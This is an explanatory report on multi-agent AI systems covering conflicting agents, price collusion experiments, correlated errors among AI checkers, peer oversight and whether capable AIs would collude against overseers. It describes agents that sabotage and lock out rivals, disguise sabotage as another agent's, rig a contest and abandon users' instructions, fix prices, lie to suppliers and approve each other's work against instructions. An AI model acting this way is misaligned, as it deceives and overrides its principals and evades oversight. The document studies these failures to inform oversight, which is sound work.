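In the consultancy that Shen and colleagues studied, some agents refused to take part, and the others worked around them and still delivered a proposal. A single agent might do the same when it meets an obstacle, but this doesn't show that the team is one agent, because each member may just have been finishing its own task. An overseer could test whether the agents share a goal by removing different members, changing the client's request and checking whether a shared goal predicts what happens. If the team keeps finding new ways to pursue the same plan, replacing agents one at a time is unlikely to stop it, and she will have to change the goal or shut down the whole group.

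## What happens when the agents in a group have different goals?

The agents in the consultancy that Shen and colleagues studied all worked for the same client. In other groups, the agents have different goals. This could help an overseer, because rivals have less reason to cover for one another and may report each other. But rivals can also wreck each other's work, or discover that they all gain by cheating somebody else.

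Agents' goals can differ because people gave them conflicting instructions, because they work for different principals (as a homeowner's agent and an insurer's agent do), or because a reward makes them compete. Conflicting instructions usually arise by accident inside one organisation. An insurer's claims manager might tell one agent to pay every claim within a day, while the fraud department tells another copy of the same model to hold every claim it cannot verify.

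Rewards can create rivalry even among agents owned by one company, for example if the company ranks its sales agents by revenue and shuts down the weakest. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that if developers reward each agent during training for its apparent share of a joint result, agents may learn to exaggerate their contributions or to hide their work so that others cannot claim it.

The causes often overlap. If the insurer invites three builders' agents to bid for the roof repair, the agents have different principals and also compete for a single contract.

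### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic tested the effect of conflicting instructions in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). The researchers gave three instances of the same Claude model a virtual machine each, while a fourth machine ran an application's Python backend (its server code). They told each agent to convert the backend to a different language, and at first no agent knew about the others. They did 120 four-hour runs per model. They set up the test because they had seen similar behaviour in real use.

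Agents running on every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, protected their own, and sometimes disguised their programs as another agent's.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on how to resolve the conflict. The rest had not settled when time ran out. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. When agents running on Opus 4.8 or the Mythos models settled, it was mostly within two hours.

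The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended. Agents running on Mythos models often locked the others out before resolving anything, and in some runs they then restored access and made a truce. The researchers concluded that a model better at carrying out tasks is not necessarily better at coordinating, and can use force sooner. An overseer who checked only the program's final state would miss the lockout.

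In many of the truces, the agents removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. This was probably the best they could do, since the three instructions were incompatible and no agent had the authority to choose between them.

### Why a truce can still fail the users

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents chose a winner themselves by arranging a contest to see which programming language gave the fastest application. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. It wrote in its reasoning that it should be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". In the example Anthropic describes, Rust won, and the other two agents handed over the code and abandoned their users' instructions.

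At least two of the three users were going to be disappointed whatever happened. The contest was a problem because the agents used it to decide which two, by a standard that no user had approved. Suppose one user wanted TypeScript because it is the only language her team can maintain. A speed test ignores that reason, and she may not find out about the contest until she opens the finished program. Open sabotage would have been worse for the program, but she might have noticed it sooner because the backend would have kept breaking.

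It is hard to train this problem away without causing the opposite one. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that developers want agents to stay focused on their own tasks instead of adopting a group's plan, but agents that hold too firmly to a task may take extreme action and resist correction. The agents that sabotaged each other held too firmly to their tasks, while the losers of the contest gave theirs up without asking anyone. Their users needed an agent to stop and report that it could not do what they had asked.

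### Sellers that agree on prices

Rivals can also collude. Anthropic had three to eight agents play a Bertrand game, a standard economic model in which sellers of the same product each set a price and customers buy from the cheapest. All the sellers paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the textbook one-round game, sellers undercut each other until the price is barely above cost.

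When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. When the researchers removed every direct means of communication, the agents still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

An example shows why this can work without any messages. Suppose a product costs three sellers $10 wholesale, they all charge $14, and 90 customers buy it each round. Each seller serves 30 customers and earns $120 per round. A seller that drops its price to $13.99 gets all 90 customers and earns about $359 that round. But if the other two respond by cutting their prices to $10, it earns nothing afterwards. If it had stayed at $14, it would have earned $360 over three rounds.

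With n sellers, undercutting earns a seller about n rounds' worth of profit at once, so it is profitable only if fewer than about n rounds remain. Eight sellers therefore need more remaining rounds than three do to keep prices high. The calculation also assumes that the other sellers notice a price cut immediately. A public price board lets them do that, so it helps sellers detect undercutting as well as helping customers find the lowest price.

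All of Anthropic's sellers were Claude models. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice, which makes it easier for them to agree without communicating. Agents also fixed prices in *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, where three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds. Every model tested used the message channel to agree on price floors and enforce them.

### Vending machines run by competing models

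Agents from different developers compete in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs. In the single-player version, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. Its score is its bank balance at the end. In the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade, and report a competitor for unfair behaviour. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option.

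In earlier rounds, agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anthropic attributed such behaviour to training on business tasks and training to resist adversarial agents, and removed both for Opus 4.8. The Foundation says the behaviour then disappeared.

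*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports a smaller change. Andon Labs no longer saw the deception or power-seeking, but the model still fixed prices, though less often. In one run, it agreed on prices with competitors and raised its main drinks' prices by about 34%. When Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, it seemed to do so more from fear of punishment than on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour may depend on whether it expects anyone to enforce the rules.

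Opus 4.8 was also easier to cheat. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 and accepted prices about twice as high. In its own tests, Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material an agent reads), although added safeguards closed the gap. Perhaps the training that made earlier models hard to cheat also made them more willing to cheat others. But Opus 4.8 earned much more when Andon Labs limited how long it reasoned, and the company suspects that long reasoning had crowded useful information out of the model's memory. So the training change may explain only part of the poor result.

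Cartels formed again with the next model, Claude Fable 5. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five games between Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its proposals, and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later considered proposing it under the name "market stabilization".

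In other business simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With samples this small, a gap at least this wide would appear in about one in ten comparisons even if the two models were equally prone to form cartels.

Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. But in the four games that Andon Labs describes in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the three models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. All three models still lied to suppliers.

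The most successful models did not need cartels either. GPT-6 Sol won three of those four games without colluding, while Fable 5 fixed prices and still finished behind both of its competitors. In the single-player version, GPT-6 Astra earned more than any other model, and Andon Labs never saw it lie.

Agents in these games often recognised that they were in a simulation, and some used this to excuse their behaviour. They might therefore behave better when real customers pay, though they might behave worse if they expect no one to be checking. Still, the games show that using models from different developers does not reliably prevent collusion, because as sellers the models all gain from high prices, even if they have little else in common.

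### Does rivalry help the overseer?

Rivalry between agents can help by breaking up collusion, but it may achieve little. In a simulated vending contest, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, emailed each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times's *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The Italian news site Libero also describes the games in *Cosa succede se l'IA prende il controllo di un'attività commerciale?*. Sol proposed that nobody sell water, which cost $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15, and the other two agreed. Sol then charged $2.14, one cent below the agreed minimum, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

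Opus 5 later proposed minimum prices of its own while quietly cutting its prices on its most profitable goods. Sol refused and reported Opus 5 to management. Opus 5 also promised Kimi K3 that it would not lower its water price again that year, but twelve days later it cut the price from $2.45 to $2.29 in response to a price cut by Sol. Over the whole round, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

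These broken promises were good for customers, who do worse when every seller in a cartel keeps its word. But mistrust among sellers can weaken a cartel and still leave prices well above cost. When Sol undercut the others, its customers saved only one cent and still paid 43% more than the bottle had cost.

Sol's report is a clearer benefit. Management learned about misconduct it might have missed, without having to read a year of emails. However, Sol itself had proposed the first price agreement. A rival has a reason to report whatever hurts its own business, which is not always what hurts customers. While a cartel is profitable for all its members, none has much reason to report it.

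Conflict therefore helps an overseer detect misconduct when it harms another agent that can recognise it and report it to a person with the power to act. Even then, the overseer should check the report. In Anthropic's experiment with the shared program, some agents made their sabotage look like another agent's work, so an honest victim could have accused the wrong one.

Conflict between agents can also destroy value without benefiting anyone, as when three agents keep undoing each other's code. But some conflict is useful. In a price war, customers gain when sellers cut their prices, so a person responsible for the whole market may welcome it.

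The same can happen without sabotage. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. Agents that had no other way to coordinate flooded the system with up to 30 automatic requests a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs. An overseer would easily notice such a failure, but perhaps only after the system had stopped doing useful work.

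Rivalry between agents helps the overseer least when they can all gain at the expense of a principal or a customer. Price-fixing is the obvious case, but agents that share a reward can also have a common interest in breaking their principal's rules. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* reports on research from Stanford and Georgia Tech in which paired agents often approved each other's work against their instructions, because doing so earned both a bonus. The insurer therefore can't safely assume that three builders' agents will keep each other honest just because only one can win the contract. If the agents expect to bid against each other again after every storm, they can take turns submitting the lowest bid while keeping all the bids high.

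### What does the overseer need to know?

When one organisation has given its own agents conflicting instructions, those instructions are the most useful thing to read. If someone at the company had read the three conversion tasks side by side, they would have seen the clash before any agent started. That takes minutes, while reading the traces of a four-hour conflict takes far longer and could mislead, because each agent wrote as if the others were hostile.

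In a large group, the overseer can start by checking for conflicts between agents that have permission to change the same program, record or budget, instead of comparing every pair. She will still miss some conflicts. For example, instructions to pay claims within a day and to hold claims that cannot be verified look compatible until a claim arrives that nobody can verify in time.

When agents have different principals, the overseer usually cannot read the other side's instructions, for good reason. A homeowner would not want the insurer to know the lowest payment she would accept. The insurer does need to know whom the other agent represents, what it has the authority to agree to, and whom to contact in a dispute. The insurer should also find out whether apparent rivals have the same owner. If one contractor runs all three builders' agents, their bids are not competing with each other.

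Each principal also has to watch its own agent, because the other side may be unable to detect a lie. In one of Andon Labs' runs, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 0.79 and told a new supplier by email that the distributor had charged those lower amounts. The vending machine's owner could discover this by comparing the email with the purchase records, which the supplier can't see. But the owner profits from the lie and so has little reason to check.

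Reading the agents' instructions helps much less when the problem comes from their reward. Each seller in the pricing game was pursuing profit, as an honest seller might. Reading their messages doesn't help if they coordinate through a public price board. The overseer then has to judge the outcome, and identical prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers in fierce competition may all charge $10.01 just as sellers in a cartel may all charge $14. She can tell the two cases apart only if she knows that the product costs $10.

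Real costs are harder to establish. If the three builders' agents quote $8,000, $8,050 and $8,100 for the roof, the insurer could check the bids against its own estimate, or ask a fourth builder from outside the area to bid and see whether the quotes fall.

Courts face a similar problem with ordinary pricing software. Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* describes a US appeal court's July 2026 decision to let a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino hotels go ahead. The plaintiffs claim that the hotels fixed room rates by giving confidential data to the same pricing program and accepting about 90% of its recommendations, and that rates rose together even as occupancy fell. Another appeal court had rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that used the same software. The outcomes differed because the alleged facts differed, in particular whether the program used competitors' confidential data to recommend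 prices.

The Atlantic City court did not decide whether the claims are true, and it stressed that pricing algorithms are not unlawful in themselves. But its reasoning suggests that an outsider might look for shared confidential information and for sellers that follow recommendations because they expect their rivals to do the same. Agents that match prices on a public board share no confidential information, so an outsider would have much less evidence to work with.

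## Can AI agents be relied on to check one another?

An insurer that handles hundreds of claims a day cannot check every payment by hand, so it may use AI agents to check one another's work. For example, one agent prices a roof repair, and three more look for mistakes before the insurer pays. How much the extra agents help depends largely on whether they miss different mistakes or the same ones.

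### Three checkers and a shared blind spot

Suppose three AI agents check every payment, and a payment goes through only if none of them objects. Each agent misses 10% of faulty payments. If their errors are independent, meaning that one agent's miss doesn't change the others' chances of missing, all three miss a fault with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so on average one in 1,000 faulty payments gets through.

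Now suppose 30% of each checker's misses have a shared cause. For example, all three might accept a forged invoice if its layout looks right. A simple model divides faults into two kinds. Every checker misses the first kind, which makes up 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 of all faults. On the other 97%, the checkers err independently with probability q, which has to keep each checker's total miss rate at 10%:

0.03 + 0.97q = 0.10, so q ≈ 0.072

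The probability that all three miss a fault is then:

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.072³ ≈ 0.0304

About 30 of every 1,000 faulty payments now get through instead of one, nearly all because the checkers share a blind spot. Adding a fourth checker with the same blind spot would still let about 30 through.

The model is crude, because many real faults are harder for everyone to spot. It also leaves out false alarms. If each checker wrongly objects to 5% of sound payments, three independent checkers will together stop about 14% of them (1 − 0.95³), and a person has to review those. The insurer could require two objections before it stops a payment, but then even independent checkers would let 2.8% of the faults through.

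### How alike are copies of one model?

Anthropic found that agents running on the same model often make the same choice even when they have many options. In an early version of an experiment in which agents built a game together, 18 of 30 gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the researchers asked a group to build something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

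A shared branch name does little harm, but agents were also all doing the same thing at once when they flooded a job queue with requests. Sending requests more often helps one agent only if the others don't do it too.

Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different backgrounds and do not all run on Claude. An insurer might therefore hope to get independent checkers by buying them from different companies.

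### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

AI agents can be relied on to check one another only to some extent, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

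Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of them (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the difference may not all be due to error. Still, an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects can't count on another firm's model to correct the mistake.

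*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, with more capable models making more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, a large Qwen model judged that a small Qwen model had answered 71% of questions correctly and a Llama model 67%, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging will tend to mark that mistake as correct. The paper did not establish that similarity caused the higher scores, and it measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

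Those models are now old. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked newer models which of two responses was better and measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated, where 0 means no connection and 1 means the models always err together. (In the example of the three checkers, the correlation is about 0.28.) Five small open models, each used with two prompts, had an average correlation of 0.21. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, it was 0.56.

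Each of these three judges was right 91–93% of the time. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92). The second judge therefore catches only about 40% of the first one's errors.

A standard formula converts such correlations into an effective number of independent judges. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, that number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The ten judgements from small models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and the three from leading models to about 1.4. Adding judges can never raise the number above 1/ρ, which is 1.8 when the correlation is 0.56. The formula measures how much information the judges add to one another, not how often their majority is right. The three leading models' majority was right 93% of the time because each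 model was already accurate on its own.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, obtained a similar result with nine somewhat older models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%.

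People often disagreed about these sentences too, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But an overseer who trusted every unanimous verdict would have been wrong about one time in eleven.

Adding weaker models to a panel of judges can make it more independent than adding another strong one. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open models. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. The mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of one set of questions, slightly below the three leading models alone, and on 71.3% of a harder set, slightly above them. An insurer might use a weak model to raise extra objections without giving it an equal vote, if someone has time to check the false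 alarms.

### Does an auditor from another company help?

Even when two models give the same wrong answer, one might notice the error when it reviews the other's work. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues tested this on 300 real-world claims in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). Two agents quoted passages for and against each claim from a fixed set of evidence. A third, the auditor, decided what each quotation established without being told which side the quotation was meant to support. Ordinary software then worked out the verdict, or gave none if too little evidence had passed the audit.

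The researchers first used one of Alibaba's Qwen models as the auditor. Replacing it with one of Google's Gemma models did not make the audit more independent. When the Qwen model had judged a claim wrongly on its own and the audited procedure reached a verdict on that claim, the verdict was also wrong in 24 of 52 cases with the Qwen auditor and 32 of 59 with the Gemma auditor. This difference could be due to chance.

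The two models had much the same weaknesses. Of the 124 claims that both misjudged when working alone, they gave the same wrong verdict on 115. One claim said that two named men had been jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but called the men only "the pair". Both models declined to decide because the names were missing, while a smaller Qwen model correctly accepted the claim. In this experiment, using a model of a different size led to more independent judgments than using one from a different company.

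The audits still raised accuracy by 3 to 10 percentage points when the researchers used the audited verdict, where available, in place of a single model's. However, they also overturned 4 or 5 of every 100 correct verdicts. Asking the smaller Qwen model five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and taking the majority answer raised its accuracy by about 3 points at a similar cost. All the models were small, so the result may not hold for leading ones.

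An overseer can measure shared blind spots directly by planting known faults and counting how often all the checkers miss the same one. A precise estimate would require many faults. If the checkers all miss the same 3% of faults, planting 100 would produce only about three joint misses. The overseer would also tend to plant the kinds of fault that people have already thought of.

### Can an agent tell whom to believe?

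Checkers in a group also hear from each other, so they have to decide which reports to trust. Anthropic tested whether a Claude model could detect an unreliable source. In each trial, the model made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on partly overlapping reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the model that a scout might lie, but it could find out by noticing contradictions.

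As the scout lied more often, the share of correct routing decisions fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5. Newer models generally did better. The method works only when the sources overlap, because nobody can contradict a lie about something that only one scout has seen. It also becomes unreliable if sources share errors, because a scout that reports the truth looks like the liar when two others make the same mistake.

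The opposite problem arises when one agent is right and the rest are wrong. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates, Ana and Ben. All four know the same three points in Ben's favour, and each also knows one point in Ana's favour that the others don't. Ana has four points to Ben's three, but every agent starts out seeing three for Ben and one for Ana. The group will choose correctly only if each agent shares the point it alone knows and takes the others' points seriously.

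Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems of this type, with 400 trials per model. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the facts that all four agents had pointed to the wrong answer. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. This is clear evidence for using one system when its context can hold everything relevant, though the advantage may shrink as models improve.

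Making agents more sceptical of one another protects a group from a liar but makes it more likely to ignore the one member with the decisive fact, so uniformly raising or lowering trust would not solve both problems. Anthropic points out that human institutions make trust conditional. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with something to gain but protect a lone witness.

An overseer could ask every checker to submit its facts and verdict before it reads the others'. This would bring out the private facts about Ana and stop the checkers from copying each other's mistakes, but it would not remove blind spots they already share.

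### How many agents could have prevented the harm?

A checker that notices a fault also needs the power to act on it. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) define a process as having peer k-oversight if, whenever harm occurs, at least k agents each had, at some point, a way to prevent it whatever the others did from then on.

In one example, three factories each dump one load of waste, in turn, into one of three lakes, A, B and C. Two loads in the same lake kill its fish. The first factory can use lake A or B, the second B or C, and the third C or A. If the first two choose A and B, the third can still save all the fish by choosing C, so it is responsible if it chooses A. But if the first two choose A and C, the third has no safe option. No factory could have guaranteed a good outcome by itself at any point, so by this definition nobody is responsible.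 A single company that controlled the second and third factories could always prevent the harm, so the process has one-oversight.

In a larger version, three more factories with the same choices follow the first three, and it takes four loads of waste to kill the fish in a lake. If one agent controls all six factories, it can spread the waste evenly, but no second agent can prevent harm if it fails. Suppose instead that Red controls factories 1 and 4, Amber 2 and 5, and Green 3 and 6.

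After the first three factories have acted, either each lake has one load, or one lake has two, another has one and the third has none. In the first case, the fish are safe, because only two of the remaining factories can reach any one lake, so no lake can end up with more than three loads. In the second case, only the lake with two loads can reach four, and only if both remaining factories that can reach it choose it. Different agents control those two factories, so if the fish die, either agent could have prevented it by choosing another lake.

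Two agents are enough for this. If one controls the first three factories and another controls the last three, either can save the fish by putting one load in each lake. Mohsen and Naumov proved more generally that if any assignment of decisions achieves k-oversight, some assignment to just k agents does too. They also give an efficient method for finding such an assignment or showing that none exists. An overseer who wants two agents able to prevent every harm may therefore not need a large group.

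However, the definition covers only what agents are able to do, not whether they will notice the danger or choose to act, so all k may fail. If two agents each fail to act 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time when their failures are independent, but about 3.5% of the time when 30% of the failures have a shared cause, as in the model above. Mohsen and Naumov describe two-oversight as protection against a single rogue agent, but it works only if the other agent is competent and willing to act.

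The overseer also has to define harm carefully. In the examples, harm means dead fish in any lake, because otherwise a factory could "prevent" harm in one lake by poisoning another. If an insurer lets both its pricing agent and its fraud agent block any payment, either can stop a wrongful payment, but this doesn't help a homeowner whose valid claim one of them blocks.

### Would very capable agents collude against their overseers?

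So far, the checkers have failed because they made mistakes or lacked power. They might also deliberately let faults pass. Researchers disagree about whether people could prevent this among systems far more capable than humans.

Drexler argued in 2022 that AI agents could be relied on to check one another. He listed conditions that make collusion harder: many participants, a plan that fails if even one refuses, different histories and objectives, restricted communication, one-off decisions, and little shared knowledge of the situation. An engineering company could create many of these conditions by having several systems propose designs for a power station and others look for flaws. None of the systems would remember earlier projects, and they could exchange only certain documents. A system that wanted to hide a dangerous weakness in its design would need every critic able to find it to stay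 silent, without knowing which systems the critics were or what objectives they had.

He claimed only that some arrangements of very capable systems can resist collusion, so an example of one that fails does not refute him. He also accepted that copies of one model may support each other's deceptions, and said that for some purposes people should count them as one source.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that if twenty systems much smarter than people would all gain by cooperating, people should not expect to stop them. Such systems might predict one another's behaviour well enough to cooperate without exchanging messages, or find a method that no person has thought of. He also objected that a system that checks others for deception has to become good at reasoning about deception. He thought it less dangerous, though still very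 dangerous, to build one system that works on a single engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it begins to think about minds at all.

*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, makes a similar case. It compares the plan to a few children governing a city of sociopaths by rewarding informers from a treasure chest, which works only until the sociopaths can take the chest. A monitor also has to be clever enough to understand the other systems' tricks but not so clever that it becomes a threat itself.

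Yudkowsky and Drexler picture advanced AI differently. Yudkowsky imagines systems with lasting goals of their own, which would give them something to bargain over. Drexler thinks a system can perform a task at a superhuman level without having goals beyond it, although he designed his safeguards for the case in which some systems do have dangerous goals. They also disagree about whether people can keep control of what the systems know and whom they can communicate with. If the AI critics can work out who the other critics are and how they will act, much of the protection in Drexler's proposal disappears. One human critic of the proposal doubted that developers would restrict communication at all, since much of the commercial value comes from connecting models to the internet.

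Current experiments provide some evidence for each side. The agents that fixed prices colluded without superhuman ability or private messages, but they met repeatedly and could see each other's prices, conditions under which Drexler expected collusion to be easier. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the players do best by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Although the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and cheated at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Similar agents can therefore fail to reach a bargain that would benefit them all, though more capable ones might reach it.

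The research on shared errors suggests that one of Drexler's conditions is harder to meet in practice. If the most capable models make the most similar mistakes, buying them from different companies provides less variety than it seems to. But similar mistakes don't imply similar goals. An honest checker with a blind spot will usually miss planted faults of that kind, so an overseer can discover the problem by testing. But a colluding checker might report the planted faults and let the real ones through.

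Researchers could learn more by keeping the communication, memory and variety of a group fixed and measuring whether collusion becomes more common as the models improve. Collusion spreading across many different arrangements would be strong evidence against Drexler's proposal. If it stayed rare, that would be weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, because his prediction concerns systems much more capable than any researchers can test today.

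## How much management does a group of agents need?

A group of agents still needs management even when the agents check one another. Someone or something has to divide up the tasks and resolve conflicts, and people have to give instructions, answer questions and review results. Agents can already do some of this work. How much is left for people depends on how well the agents coordinate and how much of their output a person still has to check.

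### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

When Anthropic searches software for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit), it often assigns separate agents to separate pieces of code. In a 2026 trial, Anthropic instead told 45 agents to find vulnerabilities in the same 15 open-source projects and gave them a forum to coordinate on. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and another agent decided which were real and new.

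With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 per vulnerability. Separate agents running on the same model found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about 310,000 per vulnerability. However, the separate agents had instructions to focus on each project's core code, and about half of what the group found was outside it. Within the core code, the two methods seemed to find about the same number of vulnerabilities per token.

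The group's advantage therefore came largely from choosing where to look. Nobody divided the projects among the agents, who built their own tools and specialised in particular types of flaw. Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets of results, so each method missed flaws that the other found. Anthropic expects coordinated groups to beat separate searches in future, but this trial doesn't show that they do.

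A supervisor has little to coordinate in a task like this, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil another's work, but she may have a lot to review. If a person needs an hour to confirm each reported flaw, 266 flaws take more than six working weeks.

### Up to eighty agents building a game

Coordination is harder when agents build on each other's work. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to make a text-based fantasy game for the web browser, and let each group run for 12 hours. To change the game, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that someone must merge into the main version. If two pull requests alter the same lines, they conflict, and someone has to reconcile them.

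Anthropic tracked the share of pull requests that the agents had merged by the end. This measures how much of their work went into the game, but not how good that work was.

The researchers also measured code sharing, meaning how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents. A file counts for more if the agent wrote more of it. For example, if an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, and other agents wrote the rest, its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent that never edits a shared file scores 0.

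With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of pull requests that were merged fell steeply as the groups grew. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but closed few of them. Agents editing the same files often made conflicting changes, which they then abandoned. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their pull requests, but only because the typical agent kept almost entirely to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merged share with relatively high code sharing.

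Separate files make it easier for an overseer to tell which agent wrote what, but they don't guarantee that the parts fit together. All the groups made bad games, with baffling interfaces and a pace that no human player could follow. Anthropic also tried assigning roles and making one agent the chief executive, but neither made much difference. It concluded that models still need a lot of human direction for this kind of work. The agents could organise the programming but had poor taste in games, and organising them differently would probably not have fixed that.

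### When is a team worth the trouble?

For many tasks, one agent does better than a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools and total computing budget.

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied widely. In financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. In a Minecraft planning task, a team whose agents didn't communicate lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%.

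The difference depended mainly on whether the task could be split. One agent can study a company's regulatory filings while another reads the news about it, and an orchestrator can combine what they find. To make a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts the wall. One team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the third agent's work was necessary. The agents' messages to each other used up part of a fixed budget.

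Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of the tasks. But on a set of office tasks where single agents already succeeded 63% of the time, teams of peers reached 66%. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results, and all the language models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models succeed at more tasks alone, so a team may no longer be worth using for some tasks where it helped then.

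The study reports that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody compared their answers, but only 4.4-fold with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures create, not the rate of failed tasks, which was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

The best team size also depends on the work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents building web applications and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, the tokens used for coordination outweighed the savings. This result applies to one way of working and measures token use, so it doesn't show which team size produces the best application.

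### How teams go wrong

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) sorted failures in teams of agents into 14 types, using 1,642 traces from seven systems, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). Some failures come from the system's design, such as unclear roles. Others arise when agents misunderstand one another or withhold information, or when nobody checks the result properly.

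*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models would not prevent all these failures without better organisation. But better organisation may not be enough either. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes what appears to be an earlier version of the study, in which clearer roles and better orchestration failed to solve the problem. Assigning roles also made little difference in Anthropic's game trial, where changing the model had a large effect.

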